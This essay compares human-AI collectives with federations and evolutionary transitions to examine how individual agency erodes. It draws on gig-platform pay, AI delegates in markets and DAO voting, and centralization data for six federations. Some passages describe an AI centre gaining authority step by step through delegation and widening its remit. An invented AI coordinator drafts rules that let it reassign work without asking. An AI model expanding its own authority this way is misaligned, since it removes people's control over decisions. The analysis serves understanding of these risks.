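# Protecting Individual Human Agency Inside Tightly Integrated Human-AI Collectives

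## Human-AI collectives and the comparison with federations

A human-AI collective is a group of people and AI systems whose joint decisions depend on constant exchange between them, which makes any one member's part hard to separate out. A driver whose jobs and pay are set by software that is directing thousands of other drivers at the same time belongs loosely to such a collective, while someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe does not. These collectives raise the problem of how a member can remain a real decision-maker inside a whole that is stronger and better informed than any of its members. Federations such as Switzerland, Canada and the United States, where smaller governments share power with a central one, have faced a version of this problem for generations, and their long record provides evidence of what works and what fails.

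Experiments show how hard it is to separate human and AI contributions to a group's results. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), groups that mixed people with AI agents did better at a word-guessing task than groups of only people or only AI. In the mixed groups, both the people and the agents changed their strategies in response to each other. The people would have played differently without the agents, so their contribution can't be calculated by subtracting the agents' share from the group's score. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on such groups, starts from the same premise.

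A component unit is a part that has, or claims, the right to make some decisions itself. In a federation this is a state or province, and in a collective it is a person. The centre is whatever makes binding decisions for the whole, which may be a federal government or the operator and AI systems that coordinate a collective.

### From platforms to linked brains

Platform work is the loosest kind of collective and is now common. The ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026), a treaty from the UN labour agency, defines a digital labour platform by its use of automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026), it is the first global treaty with binding standards for such work. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), on gig workers in India, lists what working under these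 systems usually involves: constant monitoring, continuous assessment, decisions that take effect automatically, a system instead of a human boss, and little explanation.

Uber is the best-documented case. Its UK fares once depended on distance and time, and the company kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London, which lets the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently, partly based on factors that Uber does not disclose. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers, who had obtained their records using their data-protection rights. In the year after the change, Uber's median cut rose, and its cut on some trips reached 50%. Most drivers earned less per hour and waited longer between jobs, and they could no longer predict a trip's pay from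 similar earlier trips. Drivers cannot see what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking. The drivers in the study volunteered through an organisation that represents gig workers, so they may not be typical, but the records came from Uber's own systems.

A driver can log off, and each trip has one identifiable driver. Integration goes further when an AI assistant acts in a person's name. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), on negotiation among several parties, distinguishes AI advisors and coaches from AI delegates. Delegates matter most for agency. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested them in a real market. Claude interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price, and how they wanted to bargain. Each person's agent then posted listings, haggled and closed deals, and nobody could intervene once trading had begun. In the run whose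 deals were honored, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned. Most participants were still pleased, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave some participants a weaker model without telling them. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did. Participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred the results they got with the weaker one. This was a small pilot among Anthropic employees who volunteered, but it suggests that members of a collective may not defend themselves, because they may not notice that they are at a disadvantage.

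AI agents also vote on people's behalf. Arbitrum DAO, an online organisation whose members govern it with tokens called ARB, lent 7 million ARB of voting power to a project named Event Horizon to draw more people into its decisions. Event Horizon then built AI agents on what it calls an emperor-consul model: the member states broad wishes in a chat, and the "consul" keeps voting on that basis until told otherwise. Curia, a delegate that votes on behalf of other members, objected that the organisation had approved a public voting pool but had never ratified a change to AI-driven voting. In the discussion of the *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, 189 of Event Horizon's own voters backed a cut to 100,000 ARB, 25 wanted no change and 3 wanted to end the loan. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) reports that agents on the UOMI Network already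 cast token holders' votes under preset rules.

The tightest integration is still mostly experimental. In AI-supported deliberation, software joins the discussion. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026), by De Liddo and colleagues, describes AI as adding machine actors to a network of people who are reasoning together. According to the summary of their proposal in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the software would track arguments and unresolved tensions and make trade-offs visible, and it should assist human judgment without replacing it. Brain-to-brain interfaces let people communicate without speaking. *BrainNet* (2018) linked people in threes to play a block-turning game. Electrodes on the scalp read the decisions of two senders, and magnetic pulses delivered them to the brain of a receiver, who still made the final choice about whether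 to turn the block. Five groups averaged 81.25% accuracy, and receivers learned from the signals alone which sender to trust. No AI coordinated these groups, so the experiment shows how closely members can be linked but provides little evidence about a powerful centre.

### Agency, mediation and absorption

A member's agency in such a collective has three parts: forming their own judgment, deciding some matters alone, and affecting what the collective does. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a more detailed definition, treating agency as a profile of capacities, such as representing the world, choosing, planning and learning, each of which a system has to a greater or lesser degree. They add that an organised group can consist of agents and also be an agent itself. A collective may therefore become more capable of acting while its members become less capable.

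One person can also have some of the three parts without the others. Uber drivers decide for themselves when to log in, but they have almost no influence on the pricing rule, and they can't judge whether the split is fair without knowing the passenger's fare. An Arbitrum member with a consul may have more influence on the collective than before, because their vote now gets cast, but may give less thought to each proposal.

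People often give up agency willingly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counts it as a loss of human agency both when people delegate key decisions to AI and when AI systems make decisions that reduce human control. A person can also lose agency without becoming less able. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, gives the example of a user who could still write a public comment that reflects their own values but submits one that does not.

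Mediation means that AI selects information, frames options, or drafts or speaks for people, while they keep the formal power to decide. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a system can shape a person's judgment by shifting their attention and confidence, even if that person remains responsible for the final decision. It also criticizes debates about human oversight for focusing on the judge or doctor who uses the system and neglecting the person the decision is about.

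Absorption means AI taking over a decision so that the person's own judgment no longer affects the result. If the result would have been different had the person judged differently, the decision was only mediated. In Anthropic's market, sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item sold, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named. Once the analysis allowed for those prices, the instruction to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect. The same assistant can therefore mediate a seller's decision about price and, as far as anyone could measure, absorb the decision about how to bargain. Absorption can also happen before a person sees anything. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) observes that a lawyer or engineer who receives the work of a team of AI agents inherits what those agents have already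 planned, debated and revised.

### What a federation is

A federation has two levels of government, each with final authority over some matters. Da Silva (2023), in *Federalism as an institutional doctrine*, reduces federalism to the question of "who can decide what when", with at least two bodies holding such authority. Typically the central government runs defence and foreign policy, and the states or provinces keep other fields. Citizens elect both levels, and both govern them directly.

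The bargain behind this division matters most for the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) explains that a constitution typically fixes the division of powers and that neither level can alter it alone. A unitary state may also let its regions decide a good deal, but the national legislature can usually take that power back at will. A confederation has the opposite problem. Its members may typically leave and can veto much of what the centre does, and the centre gives orders to governments, not citizens. The thirteen American states tried a confederation after 1781 and found that their centre could neither enforce laws nor secure trade between them, which led to the constitution that took effect in 1789.

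By this standard a labour platform resembles a unitary state. Drivers have only the discretion that the company gives them, and Uber could replace its pay formula over their opposition. A federal arrangement would need some terms that the operator could not change alone.

### The two dangers

de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, name two dangers that every federation faces. If the centre is too strong, it overawes the units. If it is too weak, the units free-ride, each enjoying what the others pay for, until the union falls apart.

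States in a federation have a strong incentive to free-ride. Suppose ten states fund a common army, and each dollar buys three dollars' worth of security, shared equally among them. If every state pays a dollar, each gets three dollars' worth of security. But a state's own dollar brings it only thirty cents' worth, so each is better off letting the others pay, and if they all do this there is no army. A small group of states might prevent this by threatening to expel those that don't pay. When there are many members and no reliable way to see who has paid, a central authority has to collect the money and punish those who withhold it. Any authority strong enough to do that is also strong enough to take over matters the states meant to keep for themselves.

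This is why easing one danger aggravates the other, as de Figueiredo and colleagues stress, although their model identifies conditions under which a federation can escape both. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo, 2005) states the general requirement that the rules be self-enforcing. Because no outside enforcer exists, the centre and the states must each follow the rules because breaking them would leave them worse off.

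Both dangers carry over to a human-AI collective. Members can free-ride by taking the pleasant jobs and leaving the rest to others. They can also free-ride by not reading proposals carefully. Reading one carefully takes a member an evening and benefits everyone slightly, so each member has reason to let the software judge. If all do so, the group may lose what made mixed groups do better than AI-only ones in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

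### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

Liu calls a team of AI agents a "partial organizational analogue": it has to divide and coordinate work as a firm does, but lacks the trust, identity and moral accountability that hold a firm together. The likeness between collectives and federations is partial in much the same way. (Biology offers another comparison, with once-independent cells that became parts of bodies, though federations have the advantage that their members argue over the terms and write them down.)

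Human-AI collectives and federations share a basic predicament. Members join because the whole can do what they cannot do alone, and the gains grow with scale. The power that produces these gains also gives the centre the means and a reason to expand its authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) imagines a highly capable AI as the upper tier of government and shows how it could gain authority without seizing it. Lower legislatures see how well it handles its first tasks and hand it more, each time by a proper democratic vote, until they have little authority left. Problems also spill over from one field into another, so an agent that is good at spotting the connections always has a case for widening its remit.

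Many federal systems appeal to subsidiarity, the principle that a higher level should act only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. This limits the centre as long as provincial officials are about as competent as federal ones. The comparison with federations weakens when an AI outperforms every lower level at nearly everything, because the principle then almost always permits the AI to act and gives people little protection. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that one reason to limit the centre remains, which is that people may prefer to govern themselves even when the results are worse. This reason is arguably stronger for persons than for provinces, which matter mainly because of the people who live in them.

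In most other respects, a person is in a weaker position than a province. A province has territory, tax revenue and officials of its own, and some states have had armed forces. These give it leverage because it can withhold something the centre needs. A person can withhold labour, knowledge or cooperation, but one person's refusal will rarely matter among thousands or millions. Federal thought offers a partial model for people without territory. In the early twentieth century, Karl Renner and Otto Bauer developed a form of autonomy for scattered minorities with no land of their own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, but their units were still groups. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that leaving AI policy to individual states does not give a person the standing to contest an algorithm's decision, and proposes basing authority on representative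 communities instead. If that is right, individuals may need some body of their own between themselves and the centre.

The most serious difference is where a member's preferences come from. The *Federalist Papers*, which defended the American constitution in the 1780s, argued that citizens would feel closer to their state governments than to the new centre, because they would see the states administering justice every day. A state's will to resist the centre therefore came from a source the centre did not control. A person in a human-AI collective may get the news, the options and the arguments for each option from the centre itself, and experiments have begun to measure how far AI can change people's judgment. If that person agrees to give the centre more power, the agreement is weak evidence of their own preferences, because the centre helped to form it.

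It also matters whom the centre answers to. Citizens elect a federal government, but a platform company's drivers do not vote for its directors, who answer to shareholders. *Self-governing systems* (2025), a study of institutions made up of people and AI components, considers whether the AI works for the people inside the system or serves as a proxy for others outside it.

### An invented cooperative

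In this invented example, a care cooperative has 300 members, who visit elderly and disabled people at home. They own it jointly and elect a small board. An AI coordinator decides who visits whom, in what order and at what hours. The members make the rules by majority vote, for instance on how to share out weekend shifts or whether to pay for travel time. Few of them have time to read every proposal, so each has an AI assistant that learns the member's wishes, reads the proposals and casts the member's vote. A member can overrule the assistant before voting closes. One supplier provides the coordinator and all 300 assistants, and they all run on the same model.

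Ines, a member, has visited the same man for four years. The coordinator calculates that moving him to a colleague would save forty minutes of driving a day, and drafts a rule that would let it make such changes without asking. Ines once told her assistant that she wanted shorter days, so the assistant votes for the rule. She learns of the change when she sees another name on Monday's schedule. Nobody has broken a rule, and Ines could have overruled the vote if she had read the proposal.

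## How independent parts become components of a larger whole

The members of Ines's cooperative could still dismiss their AI coordinator and arrange the visits themselves. In ten years they may no longer know how. Evolutionary biologists study a slower and more complete loss of independence. Several times in the history of life, units that once lived and reproduced alone have become parts of something larger and can no longer do either. Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition in individuality. Genes joined into chromosomes, microbes merged into complex cells, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed.

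### From free bacterium to mitochondrion

The mitochondrion, which supplies most of the usable energy in an animal cell, descends from a free-living bacterium. Well over a billion years ago, this bacterium entered a partnership with an archaeon, a different kind of microbe. The partnership was probably loose at first and may at times have been hostile, and both partners could presumably still live alone.

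The partners then specialize. Once one reliably supplies a substance, the other can lose the genes for making it without harm. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026) describes the usual result, in which units that depend on others for an essential function lose the ability to exist without them. This ability decays because life in the partnership no longer requires it, without either partner having to take it from the other.

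The mitochondrion's genes show how far the decay can go. Its free-living ancestor probably had thousands of genes. A human mitochondrion has 37, and only 13 code for proteins. It needs more than a thousand kinds of protein to work, and the genes for nearly all of them are now in the cell's nucleus. Some of the bacterium's genes moved there, while others disappeared.

Parts that depend on each other can still conflict. A mitochondrion that copies itself faster than its neighbours can spread within a cell even if it supplies less energy, so the partnership survives only if this competition is limited. In most animals only the mother passes on mitochondria, which largely keeps rival lineages out of the same cell. Bodies control their cells in a similar way, by letting only a few of them found the next generation. Cancer arises when these controls fail. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*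 (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey gives the extreme case of tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread from one animal to another and have evolved as separate lineages for many generations.

In a completed transition, natural selection acts on the whole. Cells whose parts work well together leave more descendants, which inherit the same arrangement, and the parts reproduce only when the cell does. A change that makes one part less independent can then spread because it helps the cell. The order of events can vary, though. Rainey describes experiments in which cheating microbes that exploited a simple group later seeded new groups.

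The two partners in the complex cell ended up with unequal roles. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium came to supply the cell's energy. Rainey stresses that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will end up in control.

### Could people and AI form a new individual?

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg applied this history to AI in a 2025 essay, excerpted in Complexity Digest's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They argue that as humans and AI come to depend on each other, the two could start to function as one individual, with selection acting on the combination. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early mechanisms they see. AI already influences whom people meet and which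 jobs and schools they get into. People train AI, which then changes how people behave, and those who rely on it for memory and decisions find it harder to do without. In the future they imagine, humans would provide reproduction and energy, as mitochondria supply energy in a cell, while AI served as the informational hub, like the nucleus. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes their description of AI's place in this collective, "not as a separate agent, but as a core architectural element".

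An important difference between AI and the bacterium is that people made AI. In a 2026 paper, Rainey calls a transition autogenic when a lineage produces the new component itself, and considers three routes by which AI could become such a component.

On one route, AI systems persist and improve but never reproduce. Today's large language models broadly fit, since companies keep retraining them. Such systems can change which people thrive and have children, which shifts selection towards the human-AI combination. But the combination has no offspring, and Rainey places it largely outside full evolutionary individuality. The case would be borderline if institutions ensured that people had children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

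AI systems might instead copy themselves with variations and form lineages of their own. Humans could then pair with them much as the archaeon did with the bacterium. Because the AI systems' interests could diverge from people's, the partnership would need policing, sanctions or some way for each side to choose its partners.

The remaining possibility is that children inherit AI from their parents, which requires no change to human DNA. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already argued that copying algorithms from the parents' devices to their children's devices would be enough. The essential requirement is a stable social rule that makes each child's AI resemble their parents' AI. Self-copying AI and inherited AI could both produce a human-AI composite that reproduces, but Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for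 an autogenic transition.

Rainey also describes a case closer to ordinary working life. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not usually have offspring. Suppose a firm encodes its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system. Someone could then copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit people and form a firm much like its parent. Market competition would favour the firms that were copied most reliably, and these would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. The supplier of Ines's coordinator would take a step in that direction if it sold the system to fifty other cooperatives with the first one's working habits built in.

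### How far the analogy holds

*When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Rainey, Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) argues that humans and AI would become parts of a larger individual only if human-AI systems varied, reproduced and transmitted their organization in ways that let selection act on the composite. These systems already vary, but there is little sign that they reproduce or transmit their organization in this way. Parents hand down devices, subscriptions and settings, which Rainey counts as elements of inheritance. But a teenager given a parent's old phone soon uses it quite differently, so the resemblance that selection would need is weak.

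Close interdependence is not enough either. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) discusses Yohay Carmel's attempt to judge human societies by their size, the specialization of their members, and how far those members are unable to live apart. Societies have clearly grown larger and more specialized over human history, and people now depend on one another for things that no small group could produce. But no human society has a separate breeding caste, and a society does not produce offspring societies just because its members cannot live apart.

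People can also see a transition coming and refuse it, which bacteria cannot do. This is probably the most important difference, and Rainey and Hochberg expect the outcome to depend more on governments and institutions than on technology. But Rainey warns that people may fail to recognise a transition that begins with a tool, because the tool looks subordinate for so long. Foresight also helps only those who can act on it. If firms with compliant staff outcompete the rest, a worker who sees the danger and refuses may lose the job to someone who complies.

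The evolutionary standard is stricter than necessary for questions of agency. An AI system that never reproduces cannot form an evolutionary individual with its users, but it can still take over their decisions. Federal governments don't reproduce either, and many have taken over powers that once belonged to their states. The biology applies best to how dependence develops, as abilities fade because nobody needs them. This can happen to a person within a few years, without natural selection.

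### When a group acts as one agent

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, responds to Rainey and Hochberg by asking what more a human-AI composite would need to be a cognitive individual too. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, address a narrower question. They propose a mathematical test for when a group behaves as a single agent, whatever its members think or feel.

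The test compares two models of the same group. In the detailed model every member makes decisions in response to the others. In the simple model there is one decision-maker, the group, which pursues a goal. One rule, τ, translates what the members do into what the group does. Another, ω, translates a change in the members' circumstances into a change in the group's. If V stands for the events in the detailed model and V* for those in the simple one, the test requires that for every change y that ω covers:

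P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

One can change something for the members, let them respond and then translate the result, or translate the change first and then let the single agent respond. Both procedures must give the same probabilities. Anything can count as an agent if every outcome satisfies its goal equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour varies with its circumstances.

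One of their examples involves two agents who want exactly the same thing. Imagine them as two carers who each choose between an old and a new timetable, and who share the benefit shown here:

| | Second carer: old | Second carer: new |
|---|---|---|
| First carer: old | 1 | 0 |
| First carer: new | 0 | 2 |

If each carer makes the best reply to what the other is doing, it is stable for both to use the new timetable, but also for both to keep the old one, because a carer who switched alone would cut the benefit from 1 to 0. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick the new timetable. The simple model therefore predicts only one of the two outcomes, and the pair fails the test even though the carers agree completely about the goal. The pair passes if each carer chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. A coordinator that recommended the new timetable to both might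 achieve the same thing and leave them better off.

A group can also pursue a goal that none of its members has. In a common machine-learning design, an "actor" chooses actions to get a high score from a "critic", while the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither aims to maximize the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, the two together act as one agent that does.

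They also simulated 1,000 citizens of five countries voting on how much their countries should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by modeling each country as a single agent. Compared with a forecast that ignored the change, the model's error was 95.0% lower under a voting scheme with payments that made honest voting the best strategy, 88.6% lower when the median vote decided, and 9.3% higher when a random citizen decided for each country. The model failed in the last case because the citizen was chosen by lottery. If the same citizen had decided every time, the country would have behaved exactly like a single agent with that citizen's goals. A country can thus act as one agent whether its citizens share power or one of them holds all of it. The test can reveal that a human-AI collective has become an agent, but it does not measure how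 much agency its members still have.

### The case for a hivemind

In *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen argue that people could have good reasons to merge, although the loss of independence has so far appeared mainly as a danger. In the broad sense, a hivemind is any group whose members together form a further agent that matters morally, which may already include couples and companies. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the whole and have no separate moral value. Danaher and Petersen see a continuum between the two, along which members can share more of their beliefs and plans, their experiences, or both. They deliberately defend the extreme form, and imagine that a polite version of the Borg, the *Star Trek* collective that absorbs whole civilizations, comes to Earth and lets each person choose whether to join.

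Danaher and Petersen first argue for open-mindedness. Many Europeans of the late 1700s accepted slavery and thought women should have fewer legal rights than men. Since moral views have changed so much, present ones may also be wrong, including the view that individuals matter most. That view is fairly recent and most common in the West, and much Buddhist thought denies that a lasting self exists. They also argue that a hivemind is less alien than it sounds. People already share photographs and thoughts all day, and would probably welcome each more intimate device as it came along.

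They present this argument as a warm-up, and it only makes the hivemind worth considering. It is also awkward for them, because people who may be wrong about their values have reason to keep the means of correcting mistakes, and this counts against any irreversible merger.

They argue that a hivemind would be desirable for four reasons. The first is intimacy, since shared experience would remove the mental barriers that remain even between lovers. The second is achievement. Modern science already needs large teams in which no single person understands the whole result, and finding a cure for cancer matters more than who finds it. Third, drawing on Buddhism and the philosopher Derek Parfit, they expect people to act more impartially once they stop seeing themselves as separate. Finally, a merged life could still be meaningful, perhaps more so, because its members would belong to something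 larger that might long outlive their bodies.

The argument from achievement plausibly supports close coordination, but it doesn't show that members have to stop being distinct. The mixed groups that did best in the experiment by Li and colleagues still consisted of distinct people and agents. In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) criticize the claim about impartiality directly. They find it unclear how a collective mind would make anyone more impartial, and note that such a mind could itself be partial. A hivemind of a thousand people might well put its own interests above everyone else's.

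The first of three objections that Danaher and Petersen answer is that people cannot simply abandon individuality. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that a human body has to settle on one plan of action and so needs a unified agent. Tim Christie argues that humans are separate organisms and that their morality reflects this. Danaher and Petersen reply that both concede that technology could change these facts. Some people, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, already report little sense of a lasting self. A hivemind might also be a larger individual, and much of what people value in individuality could carry over to it.

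The second objection is that communist regimes put the group before the individual, and millions suffered. Danaher and Petersen answer that these regimes sought equality, not a group mind, that coercion caused much of the harm, and that nobody then had the technology to unite minds. Their answer is fair but incomplete, because those regimes also gave a few people the power to speak for everyone. A hivemind that relied on an AI coordinator would have to prevent whoever controlled the coordinator from doing the same.

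Lyreskog and colleagues look more closely at that coordinator, which they call the Organizer. They classify technologies for joining minds by how directly these act on the brain and how widely information flows among participants. BrainNet acts directly on the brain but links only two senders and one receiver. The care cooperative resembles what they call a NetMind, in which software combines many people's input without acting directly on their brains. The better the Organizer works and the more people take part, the harder it becomes to tell why the group decided as it did. Thousands could contribute to a decision that none of them would recognise as their own. They also suggest that in more tightly linked networks, the members might help the Organizer become an agent itself.

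This undermines the usual ways of assigning responsibility, which assume that people who act together know it and intend it. In one experiment that Lyreskog and colleagues describe, three monkeys with linked brain interfaces steered a marker to a target for a reward. Each controlled only two of the three directions of movement, and none knew the others existed, so they solved the task together without any shared intention.

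### Consent and the way back

Whether a merger turns out well for people is a separate question from whether they freely agreed to it. In a comment on the 2025 essay, quoted by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Hochberg addresses only the first question. Hochberg calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier transitions took some autonomy from the parts but produced more complex and stable forms of organization. The complex cell has been a great success, but that doesn't show whether its parts could have declined to join, or what a person would lose by becoming part of a larger whole.

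Danaher and Petersen consider a third objection, that consent to joining a hivemind makes no sense, either because consent has no place in a hivemind or because joining one is like selling oneself into slavery. They reply that most people still live in a world of individuals and should follow that world's rules, including consent, when entering any merger. Slavery is terrible partly because slaves keep their sense of self but lose their freedom. Members of a loose hivemind could keep both, and should be free to withdraw. In a complete hivemind, no separate self would remain to lose its freedom, so joining would be closer to voluntary euthanasia. They recommend that people try moderate forms before doing anything irreversible.

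This reply works best at the two extremes. Most human-AI collectives lie between them, where a member still has a sense of self and a formal right to leave but may no longer be able to manage alone. Trying moderate forms first makes sense only if people remain able to stop. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion also passed through moderate forms, and presumably no single lost gene made its dependence permanent.

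Lyreskog and colleagues treat reversibility as one of the main things to examine in any such technology, along with its technical design and the field in which people use it. If separate individuals could re-emerge from a merged mind, it might be possible to hold each of them responsible for what the merged mind did. If they could not, Lyreskog and colleagues see no choice but to treat it as one large individual. For looser collectives to be reversible, members need permission to leave, the skills and records to work without the system, and somewhere to go without losing more than they can bear.

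The comparison with euthanasia also leaves out the effect on children, which Rainey's example of inherited AI shows. A person who chooses to die decides only for themselves, but parents who pass on an AI system under a binding social rule also decide for their children, who grow up with the system and never learn to live without it. Those children could refuse it later only if someone had preserved the older skills and was willing to teach them.

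## Why federations centralize, hold together or break up

States and provinces have kept far more independence than the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, but most have still lost a good deal of power to the centre. Their history matters to anyone who hopes to protect the members of a human-AI collective with similar rules.

Centralization is a lasting shift of decisions, money or administration from the component units to the centre. People have argued about it since the *Federalist Papers*, but *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2019) was the first study to measure it in several countries over their whole histories. The study covers Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States, and its measurements form the De/Centralisation Dataset.

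### Two centuries of small steps

The researchers scored each federation at ten-year intervals from its founding to 2010. They judged how much freedom a single state, province or canton had in 22 policy fields, including schools, policing, health care and defence. They gave each field one score for making the law and one for carrying it out, on a scale from 1 (the central government alone is in control) through 4 (the two levels share control equally) to 7 (the units alone are in control). Five more scores cover money, such as how much of its revenue a unit raises itself and what conditions come with the grants it receives. This gives 49 scores for each date. The number of dates ranges from seven for Germany and India to 23 for the United States, and the full dataset holds 3,871 observations.

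Most of the changes favoured the centre. In Australia and Switzerland, every recorded change in law-making power moved it towards the centre, as did 89% of those in the United States. Outside Canada, the units ended up with more law-making power than they started with in only one field, elections and voting in India. The centre gained most in social welfare, environmental protection and agriculture, while schools and policing stayed largely with the units in all six countries.

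The United States and Switzerland centralized the most, partly because their central governments began with so little power. Germany and India founded their present federations after the Second World War, when governments already did much more, so they started out more centralized and changed less. By 2010, five of the six federations averaged about 3 for law-making, which on this scale means the central government predominates, while Canada averaged a full point higher.

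More than three quarters of the changes in law-making power were by a single point. One point might take a field from "almost exclusively" the states' business to "predominantly" the states' business, which few voters would see as the end of federalism. Four such changes are enough to move a field from complete state control to mostly central control. Changes were much more frequent in some decades, such as the 1870s in Switzerland and the 1930s in the United States, and wars and economic crises sometimes sped up centralization. But many steps came in quiet times, and central governments sometimes gave back much of what they had taken over in wartime.

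Law-making power generally moved to the centre more than money or administration did, and this changed the units' work. *Dual versus Administrative Federalism* (Mueller and Fenna, 2022) traces the change with the same data. In a dual federation, each level makes its own laws and employs its own officials to carry them out. In an administrative federation, the centre makes most of the laws and the units implement them, as in Germany, where after 1871 the postal service was the only local federal presence. The United States began as the model of a dual federation. Its Supreme Court reasoned in 1861 that a federal government able to impose duties on state officers might fill all their time. Since then the United States and Switzerland, and to a lesser extent Australia and India, have drifted towards the German arrangement, which Mueller and Fenna call a slow and steady "Germanisation".

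The units still keep some discretion under this arrangement. A national law on disability can let each state decide how to support disabled children in its own schools, whereas in a strictly dual system the matter falls awkwardly between the level responsible for disability and the level responsible for education. But when a policy fails, those who made it and those who carried it out can blame each other, which blurs responsibility. A state government may also have more staff and more work than ever but make fewer decisions. *Party system nationalization, party centralization and legislative de/centralization in federal democracies* (2025) notes that state and provincial legislatures now tend to legislate less, and on fewer matters.

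### From shared markets to central laws

Dardanelli and colleagues trace centralization back to slow economic and social changes. Trade and travel across state borders increase, and people come to identify more with the country and less with their state. These changes affect what voters and organised interests want from each level of government. Politicians respond by taking one more step towards the centre or, less often, away from it, and each step becomes the starting point for the next.

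The same pressure can centralize one federation but not another. When cars and lorries arrived, central governments gained more control over road transport in Australia and the United States but not in Canada. Changes in the media accompanied centralization in Switzerland but not in Germany. Public attitudes help explain such differences. Germans have long strongly preferred uniform policy, while many Canadians want their province to set its own policies. In most of the six countries, people also came to expect the same standard of welfare services wherever they lived, which is hard to deliver without central rules.

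For anyone designing safeguards, the most important results concern the constitutional features that scholars had expected to slow centralization down. Four of the main ones failed the test:

| Feature expected to protect the units | What happened |
|---|---|
| The units hold all powers that the constitution does not assign (residual powers) | Australia, Switzerland and the United States have this rule and centralized heavily. Canada's provinces lack it and gained power. |
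| There are few units, which should find it easier to act together | Australia has the fewest of the six and centralized heavily. |
| Voters must approve constitutional changes in a referendum | Australia and Switzerland require this and were among those that centralized most. |
| The executive is separate from the legislature | Switzerland and the United States have this separation and centralized heavily. Canada is parliamentary and did not. |

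Such features influenced how federations centralized but had no significant effect on the direction or size of the change. Switzerland centralized mainly through constitutional amendments, each of which voters had to approve. The United States did so largely through court rulings, and in Australia the central government also made heavy use of conditional grants.

A referendum can stop a central government from taking powers the public does not want it to have, and Swiss and Australian voters sometimes put serious obstacles in the way. But a referendum does little to prevent centralization when most voters want the same pension or civil law across the country. The safeguard then works as designed, and power moves to the centre with the consent of the voters it protects.

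In Australia, Canada and the United States, however, changes in judges' views of the federal balance significantly altered the path of centralization. Dardanelli and colleagues caution, based on research on courts, that judges rarely stay at odds with mainstream opinion and elected majorities. A court may therefore slow a popular shift of power but be unable to prevent it.

The study covers only six federations, which is very few for testing more than a dozen possible causes that also affect one another, and the researchers judged each cause by comparing national histories, without a statistical test. All six countries also had some constitutional protections throughout, so the comparison cannot show how quickly a federation with none would have centralized. Schools and policing have stayed mainly with the units for up to two centuries, perhaps partly because of constitutional rules. The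 study does make it hard to believe that any one of the features in the table is enough by itself.

### Canada's exception

Canada began in 1867 as the most centralized of the four older federations, but by 2010 it was the least centralized of all six. Centralizing and decentralizing policy changes were equal in number, but the decentralizing ones were slightly larger in total, and the provinces gained most in fiscal matters. Much of the shift in law-making came in the first half of the twentieth century, with a large transfer of power over employment relations, and some of that shift was later reversed.

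Several conditions combined in Canada. The provinces are few and mostly large, their economies are only weakly integrated, and each has a powerful executive. Their premiers bargain directly with the federal government, which political scientists call federal-provincial diplomacy. Above all, many Canadians identify strongly with their province. Quebec, the second-largest province and mainly French-speaking, considers itself a nation without a state. Dardanelli and colleagues see the presence of two nations in one country as the main reason for the exception.

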